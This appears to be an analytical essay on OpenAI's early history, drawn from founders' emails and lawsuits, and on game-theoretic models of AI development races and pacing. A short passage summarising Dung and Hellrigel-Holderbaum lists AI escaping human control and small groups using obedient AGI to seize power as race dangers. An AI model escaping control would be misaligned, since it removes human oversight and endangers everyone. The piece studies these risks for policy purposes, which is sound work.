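By February Musk was telling his colleagues that the chance of "DeepMind creating a deep mind" rose every year. He wrote that it might not pass 50% in two or three years but would likely pass 10%. He wanted OpenAI to have a high sense of urgency and to achieve something significant within six to nine months. In general, he wrote, it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them.

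For most businesses that is decent advice, since overestimating a competitor usually wastes only some effort, but it is much worse if hurrying is dangerous. A lab that overestimates its rival speeds up, the rival notices and speeds up too, and the original overestimate starts to look correct. Two labs that followed Musk's rule could race hard even when neither was anywhere near AGI.

The forecast was poor, as DeepMind did not come close to AGI by 2019. This was a gap in knowledge about a rival, and better forecasting could in principle have helped. But Musk received a calmer forecast the same day from Sutskever, whom he trusted. Sutskever told him that several major problems remained and that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas". Three days later, in a discussion of salaries, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really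 bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

Musk was afraid of what Hassabis would do with AGI, so he was acting on a belief about the world as well as a wish to win. He was better placed than almost anyone to check that belief, because he had invested in DeepMind and attended the meeting of its safety board. The published emails contain many statements of this fear but very little evidence for it.

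In April Musk asked Jensen Huang, who ran the chip company Nvidia, whether OpenAI could buy an early unit of a new supercomputer. In The Verge's account, he told Huang that OpenAI was a non-profit trying to build AGI safely, while "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions". Huang promised it one of the first machines. A joke in a purchase request is weak evidence, but it does show that Musk had thought about the possibility of a backfire. He seems never to have paid anyone to study it.

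At this stage OpenAI was a non-profit that needed tens of millions of dollars, but it could still refuse money and bargain quite well with one of the largest companies in the world. In September Microsoft offered $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on condition that OpenAI evaluate and promote its products. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous. Four days later Microsoft had dropped the promotion requirement and agreed that either side could walk away at any time.

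Musk was losing faith in the non-profit six months before Sutskever explained to him how much computing OpenAI would need. In December 2016, he emailed associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a non-profit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because the sense of urgency was not as high. His first recorded regret about the non-profit was therefore that it was slow, and concern about its costs came later. That points to competition as the cause, which a better estimate of the costs would not have removed.

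### The price of computing, summer 2017

Sutskever explained the change in two long messages. He wrote in June 2017 that a big cluster of processors used to let a lab run more experiments at once but could not run one large experiment quickly, so an academic lab could compete with Google. Engineers had recently learned to combine hundreds of processors on a single experiment, which could then be 100 times bigger than one machine could handle in a similar time. He thought 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. OpenAI was then training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and he said it needed ten times as many GPUs, the graphics processors that train neural networks, within a month or two.

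In July he sent a memo called "The business of building AGI". He wrote that OpenAI should go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. Spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year, he wrote, but he had reason to believe that AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware.

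The memo also lists what an organisation needs to be in the business of building "safe AGI": the best results every year, more GPUs, more staff and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". Safety research is not on the list. Sutskever didn't argue that an overwhelming advantage would allow time for careful testing, though in theory it could have, as a comfortable lead might have done for DeepMind.

This is the best example of missing knowledge in the correspondence. In February 2016 he had written that computers might be too slow for AI, "but we can't tell", and that massive clusters mattered less than ideas. Seventeen months of experiments changed his mind. He was still guessing about a lot, and in the same memo he expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years.

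The founders soon turned from the cost to the company's structure. The day after the memo, Brockman reported that Musk thought a non-profit had definitely been right early on but might no longer be, and that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk sent round an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", he wrote, and this might be another reason to change course. Brockman replied with a timetable that had a for-profit company from 2018 and a government project at a later date, which he marked with question marks. Another possible response to the likely theft of a dangerous technology is to develop less of it, or to develop it more slowly.

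In August 2017, OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and Musk wrote that this was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

### The dispute over control, autumn 2017

The founders spent the next six weeks deciding who would own the company. In late August, Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between, sent him a list of questions from Brockman and Sutskever. They would accept his control for two or three years, but they wanted an ironclad agreement that no one person would ever have absolute control of AGI. Musk called this very annoying and told her to encourage them to go start a company. Around the same time, according to The Verge's list, his money manager withheld the usual $5 million quarterly donation to OpenAI, and Musk told him to keep withholding it.

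In September Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving Musk 51.2% of the shares and themselves and Altman 11% each. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. With 16 directors he would have about a quarter of the influence, which he called his minimum comfort level. OpenAI says he also told the others that he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. That claim deserves some caution because it is a defendant's recollection of a phone call. Even without it, the emails show that Musk cared a great deal about being in charge.

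On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever backed out in an email to Musk and Altman with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, and said it therefore made no sense to create a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They told Altman that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and asked why the role mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

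They also admitted two failings of their own, one of knowledge and one of incentives. They wrote that they had been careless about what control of AGI would mean for the world, and that they "have not been seriously considering the implications of success" because it seemed hubristic. The incentive was the prospect of "financial return 2-3 years down the line", which they had let drive their decisions. They hadn't pushed on the question of control because they thought their equity was good enough, "so why worry?" They compared themselves with AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

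By their own account, the money had helped to keep them ignorant. Their shares made it comfortable not to think about the risk of a dictatorship, so they never weighed one against the other. Both would already have agreed with a report on the dangers of concentrated power, but they weren't applying the argument to themselves. They could have noticed without any research that they were close to signing OpenAI over to one person, after helping to found it so that no single person would control AGI.

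Once they did think about it, they changed course. Musk answered nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would not fund OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. This is evidence for the knowledge explanation, because two people with a large financial interest saw a danger and gave up a deal. But refusing Musk also protected their own influence over the company, and they had reconsidered who should control AGI without reconsidering whether to race for it.

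Their commitment to the non-profit didn't last either. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about it. Zilis reported that Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, which had already given OpenAI a grant, was annoyed by the move to a for-profit and might offer more if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million, a generous sum for a charity but about 1% of what Sutskever thought AGI might cost.

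By 6 November Brockman was writing in his journal that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the non-profit, because if they became a company three months later, "then it was a lie". He also thought it would be wrong to take the non-profit from Musk and convert it without him. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) quotes another entry from that year, in which he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" At the trial he testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion.

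ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI lawsuits, reports that the judge ruled these notes could support Musk's claim of fraud but could also be read in other ways, some perhaps innocent. OpenAI points out that the November entry ends with a ranked list of options in which a well-funded non-profit comes second, ahead of leaving. That seems fair. The question about the billion shows that Brockman was thinking about money, but not that he would have chosen differently without the prospect of it. It is also the nearest thing in the published documents to a figure for a founder's private benefit (the b in the earlier example).

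Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* describes an industry consumed by power struggles and profit motives, and quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute asking whether anybody really believes that love of humanity is driving any of this. That is hard to dispute as a description of autumn 2017. But a lawsuit about who took over a charity will expose quarrels about ownership regardless of what else the founders discussed, and most of the people with the most to say about safety were not parties to it.

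### Karpathy's warning and the turn to investors

In January 2018 the founders considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens. Members of OpenAI's safety team had many concerns, and Musk decided the sale would destroy OpenAI's credibility. On 31 January he told the others that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google".

Brockman's reply that night shows that he understood the danger of a race. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, and he said OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a race that stayed close until the end. OpenAI's charter, published later that year, addressed the same theme. In the same email, Brockman proposed custom hardware, a massive data centre and growth from about 40 people at the beginning of 2017 to 900 at the end of 2020. He wanted OpenAI to try to remain a non-profit,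 but noted that people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

He didn't see a contradiction, perhaps because he believed that OpenAI alone was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. If that had been true, a bigger OpenAI would have made the future safer. But this forecast about his own lab (the S in the founder's sum) was wrong, and it was very convenient. Research on how hard safety would be might have changed his mind. Warning him about races would have been pointless, because he was already warning other people about them.

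Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's first researchers until Musk hired him away to Tesla in 2017, raised a different objection the same night. He told Musk that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing, and that OpenAI was burning cash and could not raise enough to compete seriously with Google. He argued that a lab that couldn't compete but kept publishing "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could immediately copy any advance and use it at a much larger scale.

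Hoffman complained in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI had become a credible competitor to DeepMind, while Karpathy complained that it might do harm because it wasn't one. Both can be right. With the invented numbers from the founder's sum, where R is 80%, S is 40% and the extra hurry adds 12 points, a new lab lowers the total risk only if its chance of being first is above 12/40, or 30%. In December 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of even being relevant, without a dramatic change, at 0%, "not 1%". If he was right, the lab had no benefit to offset the risk from the hurry it caused.

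Someone who took this seriously had two options. OpenAI could become big enough to have a real chance of winning, or it could stop competing, for instance by giving up on AGI and doing only safety research. Karpathy recommended getting bigger. He considered a for-profit company but worried that investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions", so he preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla and fund the research by selling self-driving cars. Karpathy worked for Tesla and was writing to Musk, who ran it. Musk forwarded the email, commenting that Karpathy was exactly right. In the published correspondence, nobody replies that OpenAI could withdraw from the race.

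Somebody told the founders this plainly, and they used it as a reason to race harder. They may have considered withdrawing and rejected it for good reasons, such as a sincere belief that Google would be worse. But the option disappeared without discussion, which is closer to what the incentives explanation would predict.

Musk left in February 2018. In March Zilis told him that Altman was working on a way for four or five large companies to invest, with returns capped at 50 times their investment. The companies seemed willing to invest just to get access. By December Altman was negotiating to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. OpenAI announced its capped-profit arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $13 billion between then and 2023.

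In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI argues that the change was unavoidable because a non-profit alone could never have raised $10 billion. But Altman had told Musk in December 2018 that OpenAI probably had enough money for about two more years, even if it grew aggressively, so it was in no danger of closing. It needed billions because it had chosen to try to be first, although by 2019 that may no longer have felt like a choice.

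### Whether a cost forecast in 2015 would have changed the plan

OpenAI's founders revised their ideas about money several times, nearly always upwards.

| Date | What they expected or proposed |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | A commitment of $100 million |
| November 2015 | A public figure of $1 billion, so as not to sound hopeless |
| February 2016 | Big clusters are worth having, but ideas matter more |
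| July 2017 | Less than $10 billion of hardware to reach AGI |
| August 2017 | Well over $100 million at once, since a data centre alone might cost that |
| December 2018 | Billions every year, in Musk's view |

Probably no one could have given them a good number in 2015. Sutskever wrote in 2017 that engineers had only just worked out how to use hundreds of GPUs on one experiment, so two years earlier there was no way to spend that much money usefully. His own estimate was probably too low, even though he was among the best-informed people in the world. Still, a strategist could have given the founders a rough warning that a charity might run out of money long before it reached AGI. Hibbard made the scale of computing central to his argument in March 2016.

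The best guide to how the founders would have reacted to such a warning is their reaction to the real one in 2017, when they began designing a for-profit company within weeks. Musk had already told Altman in November 2015 that it would probably be better to have an ordinary corporation with a non-profit alongside it. An accurate forecast would therefore most likely have led them to found OpenAI as a for-profit in 2015. That would have avoided a lawsuit, but investors would have been pushing for results four years sooner.

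The comparison is imperfect, because by July 2017 the founders had 55 employees and reputations to protect. In May 2015 Altman had only an idea, which would have been much easier to drop. The forecast might also have deterred donors and researchers. According to Brockman's notes, Musk said that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw a figure of $10 billion. Some of the researchers had turned down far better pay to join a non-profit, so they might not have joined a company with the same mission.

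Musk mattered most to OpenAI's founding. In February 2023 Altman texted him, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you" (Fortune, 2026). Altman was trying to placate Musk, who was attacking him in public, but Musk had promised the billion, supplied most of the cash and called the recruits. If a forecast had persuaded Musk that a charity could not beat Google, OpenAI might never have opened. But he might still have pursued AI elsewhere. When he did reach that conclusion in 2018, he proposed building AGI at Tesla, and he later founded xAI.

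The founders could also have chosen the more modest goal of a laboratory that did only safety research, which would not have needed $10 billion. Donors apparently gave $54 million or so, more than five times Musk's grant of January 2015, which was paying for 37 research projects around the world. The founders didn't need a cost forecast to see this option, and Altman's plan in June 2015 was already to create the first general AI instead.

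Publishing a forecast would also have been risky. Karpathy noted that Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $20 billion in profit in 2016. A credible report that AGI would cost less than $10 billion might have scared off a few donors to OpenAI, then a charity. Alphabet, the company OpenAI's founders feared most, might also have learned from it that six months' profit could pay for AGI.

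## Mathematical models of races between informed competitors

By early 2018 OpenAI's founders understood their situation fairly well, and they responded by trying to grow faster. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on other people's choices, have built models of races in which every competitor understands the situation. Ignorance can't explain the danger that remains in those models, though exactly what the competitors know does matter.

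### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose two labs each choose between racing and restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. In an assurance game, each prefers restraint if it can trust the other to do the same. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) model rival nations with the following numbers, which show how good each outcome is for the side making the choice. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters much.

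| | Prisoner's dilemma: restraint | Prisoner's dilemma: racing | Assurance game: restraint | Assurance game: racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival shows restraint | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| The rival races | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gives a lab a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. The lab would therefore race even if it knew for certain what its rival would do, so the value of that information is zero.

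In the assurance game, the same information can change the decision. If the chance that the rival holds back is p, restraint is worth 5p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Restraint is therefore better if p is above a third. A lab that puts p at 20% will race, but good evidence that p is 50% would lead it to hold back. The rival needs similar evidence about the first lab, however, and accurate news that the rival is already racing would strengthen the case for racing.

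Information about the danger can change the payoffs. A lab in the prisoner's dilemma might learn that hurrying is likely to kill everyone even when nobody else is competing. If that lowers its payoff of 4 to 2 and its payoff of 2 to 1, the lab is now in an assurance game. So research on how dangerous AI is could have mattered to founders in a prisoner's dilemma, even though research on their rivals' intentions could not.

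### Knowing who is ahead

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses how careful to be, not just whether to race. A team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AGI first. That AGI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

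Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability is higher by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It would then win, which is worth about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that keeps it in first place. This level is Δ/e, the lead divided by the enmity, or full safety if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the enmity is 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

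Both teams can see that this is a bad result. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader gets 0.4 and the follower gets 0.2, whereas they would get 1 and 0.5 if the leader took every precaution and still won. But if the leader took every precaution, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.8, which would give it a payoff of just under 0.8 instead of 0.5. The calculation uses only the follower's payoffs, so a hostile follower can force down the safety of a leader who doesn't mind losing. A safety-motivated lab's good intentions therefore don't stop its rivals from making it careless.

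Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows all of them. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and when μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| μ | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
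|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the top row, two ignorant teams both choose full safety. A team that cut its safety by 0.1 would gain about 5 percentage points in its chance of winning, but it would lose as much through the extra risk in the half of cases that it would have won anyway. Once the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader has to cut corners to stay ahead in the three quarters of races where its lead is less than 1. In the remaining quarter the leader is perfectly safe, as it would have been in ignorance, so the information only adds risk.

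When μ is large, it is usually less harmful for teams to know only their own capability than to know everything. Teams that know only their own capability take risks only if they are weak, so a careless team can win only if every team is weak. When everyone knows everything, the top two teams only need to be close in capability for a careless team to win, which happens more often. The bottom row is an exception because ability matters little there and the teams are not very hostile.

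Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to their model's condition of complete ignorance, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. If so, OpenAI left that condition in 2017, when Sutskever worked out how much depended on computing and how far OpenAI was behind Google. The model implies that such knowledge can make a lab less careful, and OpenAI did speed up afterwards. But the founders also learned then that they needed a great deal of money, so the episode is weak evidence for the model.

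The same formulas give a rough idea of how another lab affects a race. With μ at 2, enmity (e) at 1 and full information, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 53%. If the newcomer is exactly as careful as its rivals, those 11 percentage points are the d in the founder's sum, the extra risk from everyone hurrying. Nobody knows how to measure μ or e for real companies, so this is not a forecast. But anyone who read the paper in 2013 could have done this calculation and learned that d might be large.

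One remedy is to make losing less painful. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added Bostrom's profit-sharing pledge to the model. If the winner must give away half of its profits to causes that every team values as highly as its own profits, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.5, and a leader that is 0.2 ahead doubles its safety from 0.2 to 0.4. So the pledge could reduce hurry during the race as well as share the profits afterwards. They suggest that it should bind only if every competitor signs it, and they find that firms gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. But the pledge only works if the winner pays, and they acknowledge that a firm with transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt the courts.

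### When luck also matters

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins, even if it is higher by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, considered this too strong, since research involves luck. In their version, a competitor whose score is higher by k wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−mk)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, and an 88% chance if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the result approaches Armstrong's.

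This changes the conclusion about information. When competitors learn each other's capabilities, some discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are nearly equal and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the harm outweighs the benefit only in highly decisive races. In other races, it is safer for all sides to know everyone's capabilities than for each to know only its own. They also regard complete ignorance as a limiting case, because a state building a technology normally has some idea how to do it. Keeping competitors ignorant is therefore not good general advice, though it may still be right for a race in which a tiny lead decides the outcome.

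They expect a race to be decisive when the technology is a new version of an existing one, and much less so when researchers are still searching for an idea that works. By that standard, the race became more decisive between 2016 and 2017, as Sutskever came to think that computing mattered more than new ideas. If he was right both before and after he changed his mind, an honest exchange of information between DeepMind and OpenAI would probably have made the race safer in 2015, but could have made it more dangerous a few years later. Nobody has measured m, so this is only an implication of the model.

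The danger also depends on how hostile the competitors are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied when states deploy a technology before learning how to limit its risks. If the states are only moderately adversarial, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state uses the risky technology only if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by the same team for the finding that a wide gap is dangerous when enmity is high but reassuring when it is low. They also cite it for the point that overestimating a rival can lead a competitor to invest too much in speed. Musk preferred to overestimate competitors, so an accurate report on DeepMind would have been useful to him if he believed it.

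### Knowing how dangerous the technology is

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models two firms deciding when to stop improving their technology. Both improve it at the same speed, and each can stop at any time but can't start again. Further progress carries a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. A disaster ends all profits permanently. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built, and the risk ends once both firms have stopped.

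Suppose one more month of progress would raise all of a firm's future profits by 1% and carry a 0.5% chance of losing them. The firm continues. A firm that knows the monthly chance of loss (the hazard rate) stops when it equals the proportional profit gain from another month.

An invented example shows how much of the resulting danger comes from ignorance. Let the profit gain be 0.2 a year and the true hazard rate be 0.04t after t years. The chance of a disaster by year t is then 1 − exp(−0.02t²). A correctly informed firm stops when 0.04t reaches 0.2, at year 5, with a 39% chance of disaster by then. A firm that believes the hazard rate is only 0.02t stops at year 10, with an 86% chance of disaster by then.

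Ignorance accounts for the difference between 86% and 39%. The informed firm knowingly accepts the remaining 39% because it counts only its own profits. Even the misinformed firm expects a 63% chance of disaster by year 10 and still thinks the profits are worth it.

Suppose a disaster would destroy ten times as much value as the firm itself stands to lose, and nobody else gains from the extra progress. A firm that counted everyone's losses would stop when the hazard rate reached 0.02.

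| | Believes the hazard rate is 0.02t | Knows the hazard rate is 0.04t |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only its own profits | Stops at year 10, 86% chance of disaster | Stops at year 5, 39% |
| Counts everyone's losses | Stops at year 1, 2% | Stops after six months, 0.5% |

Incentives do far more harm than ignorance in this table, but the choice of numbers guarantees it. The selfish firm ignores nine tenths of the harm, while the misinformed firm is wrong by only a factor of two. A public-spirited firm that underestimated the hazard rate tenfold would stop at year 5, at the same time as the well-informed selfish firm. An outsider who knew only when a firm stopped could not tell whether it was selfish or misinformed.

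The 39% would arise even without rivalry. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if the firms can see each other, the leader goes at least as far as a monopolist would, and no further than the point where a firm level with its rival would gain nothing by continuing alone. Those two points are the same when the proportional profit gain is constant, as it is here, so a monopolist would also stop at year 5. In another of their examples, the firms compete for market share, and part of the gain comes from taking the rival's customers. If that part were half of the 0.2, a firm with no customers to win or lose would stop at two and a half years, with a 12% chance of disaster.

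In this model, firms stop sooner when they learn that a technology is more dangerous, but this result assumes that the risk ends when they stop. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a risk that persists because the dangerous system still exists. A firm then weighs its profit gain against how fast the risk is growing. Learning that the background level of risk is higher than it thought can make the firm race for longer, because a firm that already faces a high chance of ruin has little left to protect. Founders who thought humanity was probably doomed anyway might have reasoned similarly.

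### Seeing and trusting a rival

In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that observe each other perfectly coordinate without difficulty. Once the hazard rate reaches the profit gain, each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too. But if firms learn of each other's actions only after a delay, the one that stops first loses ground while its unaware rival keeps advancing and adding to the danger.

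If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing only its own plan. If they do race forever, disaster is certain. Equilibria in which both stop still exist, so slow news makes this outcome possible but not inevitable. With fast news, the firms go past the perfect-information stopping point by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard rate is 1. If the unit of time is a year, racing forever stops being an equilibrium in that example once the average delay is shorter than 15 years. That requirement is very lenient, but at a hazard rate of 1, disaster is about a year away on average, so the firms have a powerful reason to stop.

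The results are worse if each firm suspects that the other is irrational and will never stop. At an average delay of two years, the formulas in the same example give these results:

- If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that the other is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both are in fact perfectly rational.
- Between 9% and 17%, they may stop together or may race forever.
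- Above 17%, it is worth stopping first in the hope that the other follows. At 50%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4%.

Better monitoring can backfire when trust is low. It encourages a firm to stop first, because the rival will notice sooner. But a firm also loses less by continuing until it sees that the rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for that, neither stops. If each firm puts the chance that the other is rational at about 8%, they can stop together when the average delay in noticing that the other has stopped is longer than about two years and four months. If the delay is between about seven months and two years and four months, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is shorter than about seven months.

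Musk's opinion of Hassabis in 2016 was close to this kind of distrust. Someone who believes a rival will never stop can agree completely about the danger of AI and still have no reason to hold back. Information about Hassabis's character might have helped, but that is hard to supply in a research paper.

### Racing and pacing

Real companies can slow down and speed up again. Two months later, as several AI company leaders were calling for pacing, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, studied firms that can choose any speed from a pause to a sprint and change it at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed, slower than a sprint. There is no risk while the best AI is no more capable than safety allows, but once it exceeds that level, both firms face a hazard rate of catastrophe. Pacing in this model means advancing only as fast as safety does.

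An example with invented numbers illustrates the results. Suppose that a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 40% a year, that its rival's progress at full speed lowers them by 30%, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year, compared with 5% if both slow down to match safety. If one firm slows down while its rival races, its profits fall by 10% a year, which is 20 points worse than if it had also raced.

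If the hazard rate above the safety limit is constant, these two figures separate the possible outcomes. Below 5% a year, the firms race, and racing is the right choice if only their profits count. Between 5% and 20%, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above 20%, pacing is an equilibrium and a permanent race is not, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

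In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, so they are playing an assurance game. None of the three ranges is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm can see what the other is doing and respond. Fudenberg and Koh show that a simple threat can sustain pacing in the middle range: each firm keeps to the safety limit as long as the other does, and races forever once the other breaks it. But a leader that slows down while its rival always races gets less than if it had raced. In one of their examples the loss is only about 1.5% of the value of racing, but a firm that cares only about profit won't accept it.

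Knowledge of the danger has a different effect in each range. Two firms that put the hazard rate at 4% will race. If the true rate is 10%, correcting their estimate makes pacing possible, but each firm still has to expect the other to pace. If the true rate is 30%, a permanent race stops being an equilibrium once both firms understand the danger. Strategic research therefore has the most effect when the danger is extreme and people have badly underestimated it. It also has to be fairly precise, because an annual estimate as wide as the range Legg gave for extinction in 2011 would leave a firm unsure which of the three situations it was in.

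Technical safety research can help even when it teaches nobody anything about strategy. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the two boundaries would fall to 2% and 8%, because firms would gain less by moving faster than safety does. Patience also helps, or at least does no harm, because a patient firm gives more weight to the higher risks later in a race.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so rivals see them late, and a firm that breaks an agreement can build up a lead before anyone reacts. In the invented example, with profits discounted at 15% a year and a hazard rate of 8%, pacing holds only if rivals see each other's progress within about two years. At a hazard rate of 15%, the delay can be about eight years, and above 20% it no longer matters. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from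 letting outside evaluators track their internal models. A founder in 2015 could have asked DeepMind to agree to something similar, though that would have meant cooperating with the company OpenAI was founded to beat.

All of these figures depend on both firms knowing and agreeing on the hazard rate. The model also fixes the number of firms at two, so it can't show whether a third should enter, the question OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders faced.

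### Whether racing serves the racer

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing isn't even in the interest of the nations that race, especially the United States. They accept for the sake of argument that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it first may be able to dominate everyone else. On that view, the rivals are in the prisoner's dilemma from the beginning of this section, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change three of these payoffs.

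They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because racing brings several dangers. AI might escape human control, a country might start a war to stop its enemy from getting AGI, or a small group might use an obedient AGI to seize power. Technical work on making AI do what its developers want would address only the first danger, and racing makes that work harder. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Tests that reveal a dangerous system are also of little use to a country that has decided not to stop.

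The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because winning may not bring domination. A small lead might not be enough, and a rival could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres. The winner could also lose control of the AI that was supposed to give it power. The payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5 because nations that cooperate could share safety research and verify each other's promises. These changes produce an assurance game.

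The last change matters most. After the first two, racing and restraint are both worth 3 if the rival holds back, and racing is still better if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, which is true in the strict sense, but racing still never gives a worse result than restraint. Their conclusion therefore depends on how much countries would gain from cooperating, and they don't estimate how likely countries are to succeed in cooperating. Even in the final version, a country does better by racing if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is below a third.

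Much of the disagreement between the optimistic and pessimistic models comes from different assumptions about how bad losing is compared with a disaster. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) set the payoffs at 1 for a safe victory, 1 − W for a safe defeat and −C for a disaster. They say that they differ from Armstrong and colleagues in letting C exceed 1, so that a disaster can be worse than winning is good. After rescaling, however, their payoffs are the same as Armstrong's with an enmity of W/(1 + C). If losing is worth nothing (W = 1) and a disaster is four times as bad as winning is good (C = 4), the enmity is 0.2, and a leader who is 0.2 ahead can choose complete safety.

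Enmity therefore depends partly on knowledge. A founder who came to see extinction as much worse than a rival's victory would have had a lower e, even if he disliked the rival as much as ever. Alexander compared these two outcomes in his essay on OpenAI. The closer the founders thought a dictatorship under Hassabis came to being as bad as extinction, the more they had to gain by racing.

Roussel and colleagues also have each state choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% chance of disaster if the racer wins. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race where luck plays a small part, their formulas imply that both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each would pause even if the other raced. When one state is well ahead, it may also happen that the leader pauses and the other takes the opportunity to race.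 The paper isn't independent support, because Dung is a co-author and two other co-authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. But the calculation is easy to check, and if C really stands for human extinction, 8.9 doesn't seem an especially high threshold.

It is much less clear that a profit-maximising company would see a disaster that way. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model lose only their profits, and a company can't lose more than everything it has. So in the earlier example the firms can knowingly accept a 39% chance of disaster, while a state that cares about its citizens' lives might pause. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier if they counted any of society's losses. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI presumably did count some, since they expected that a disaster would kill them too.

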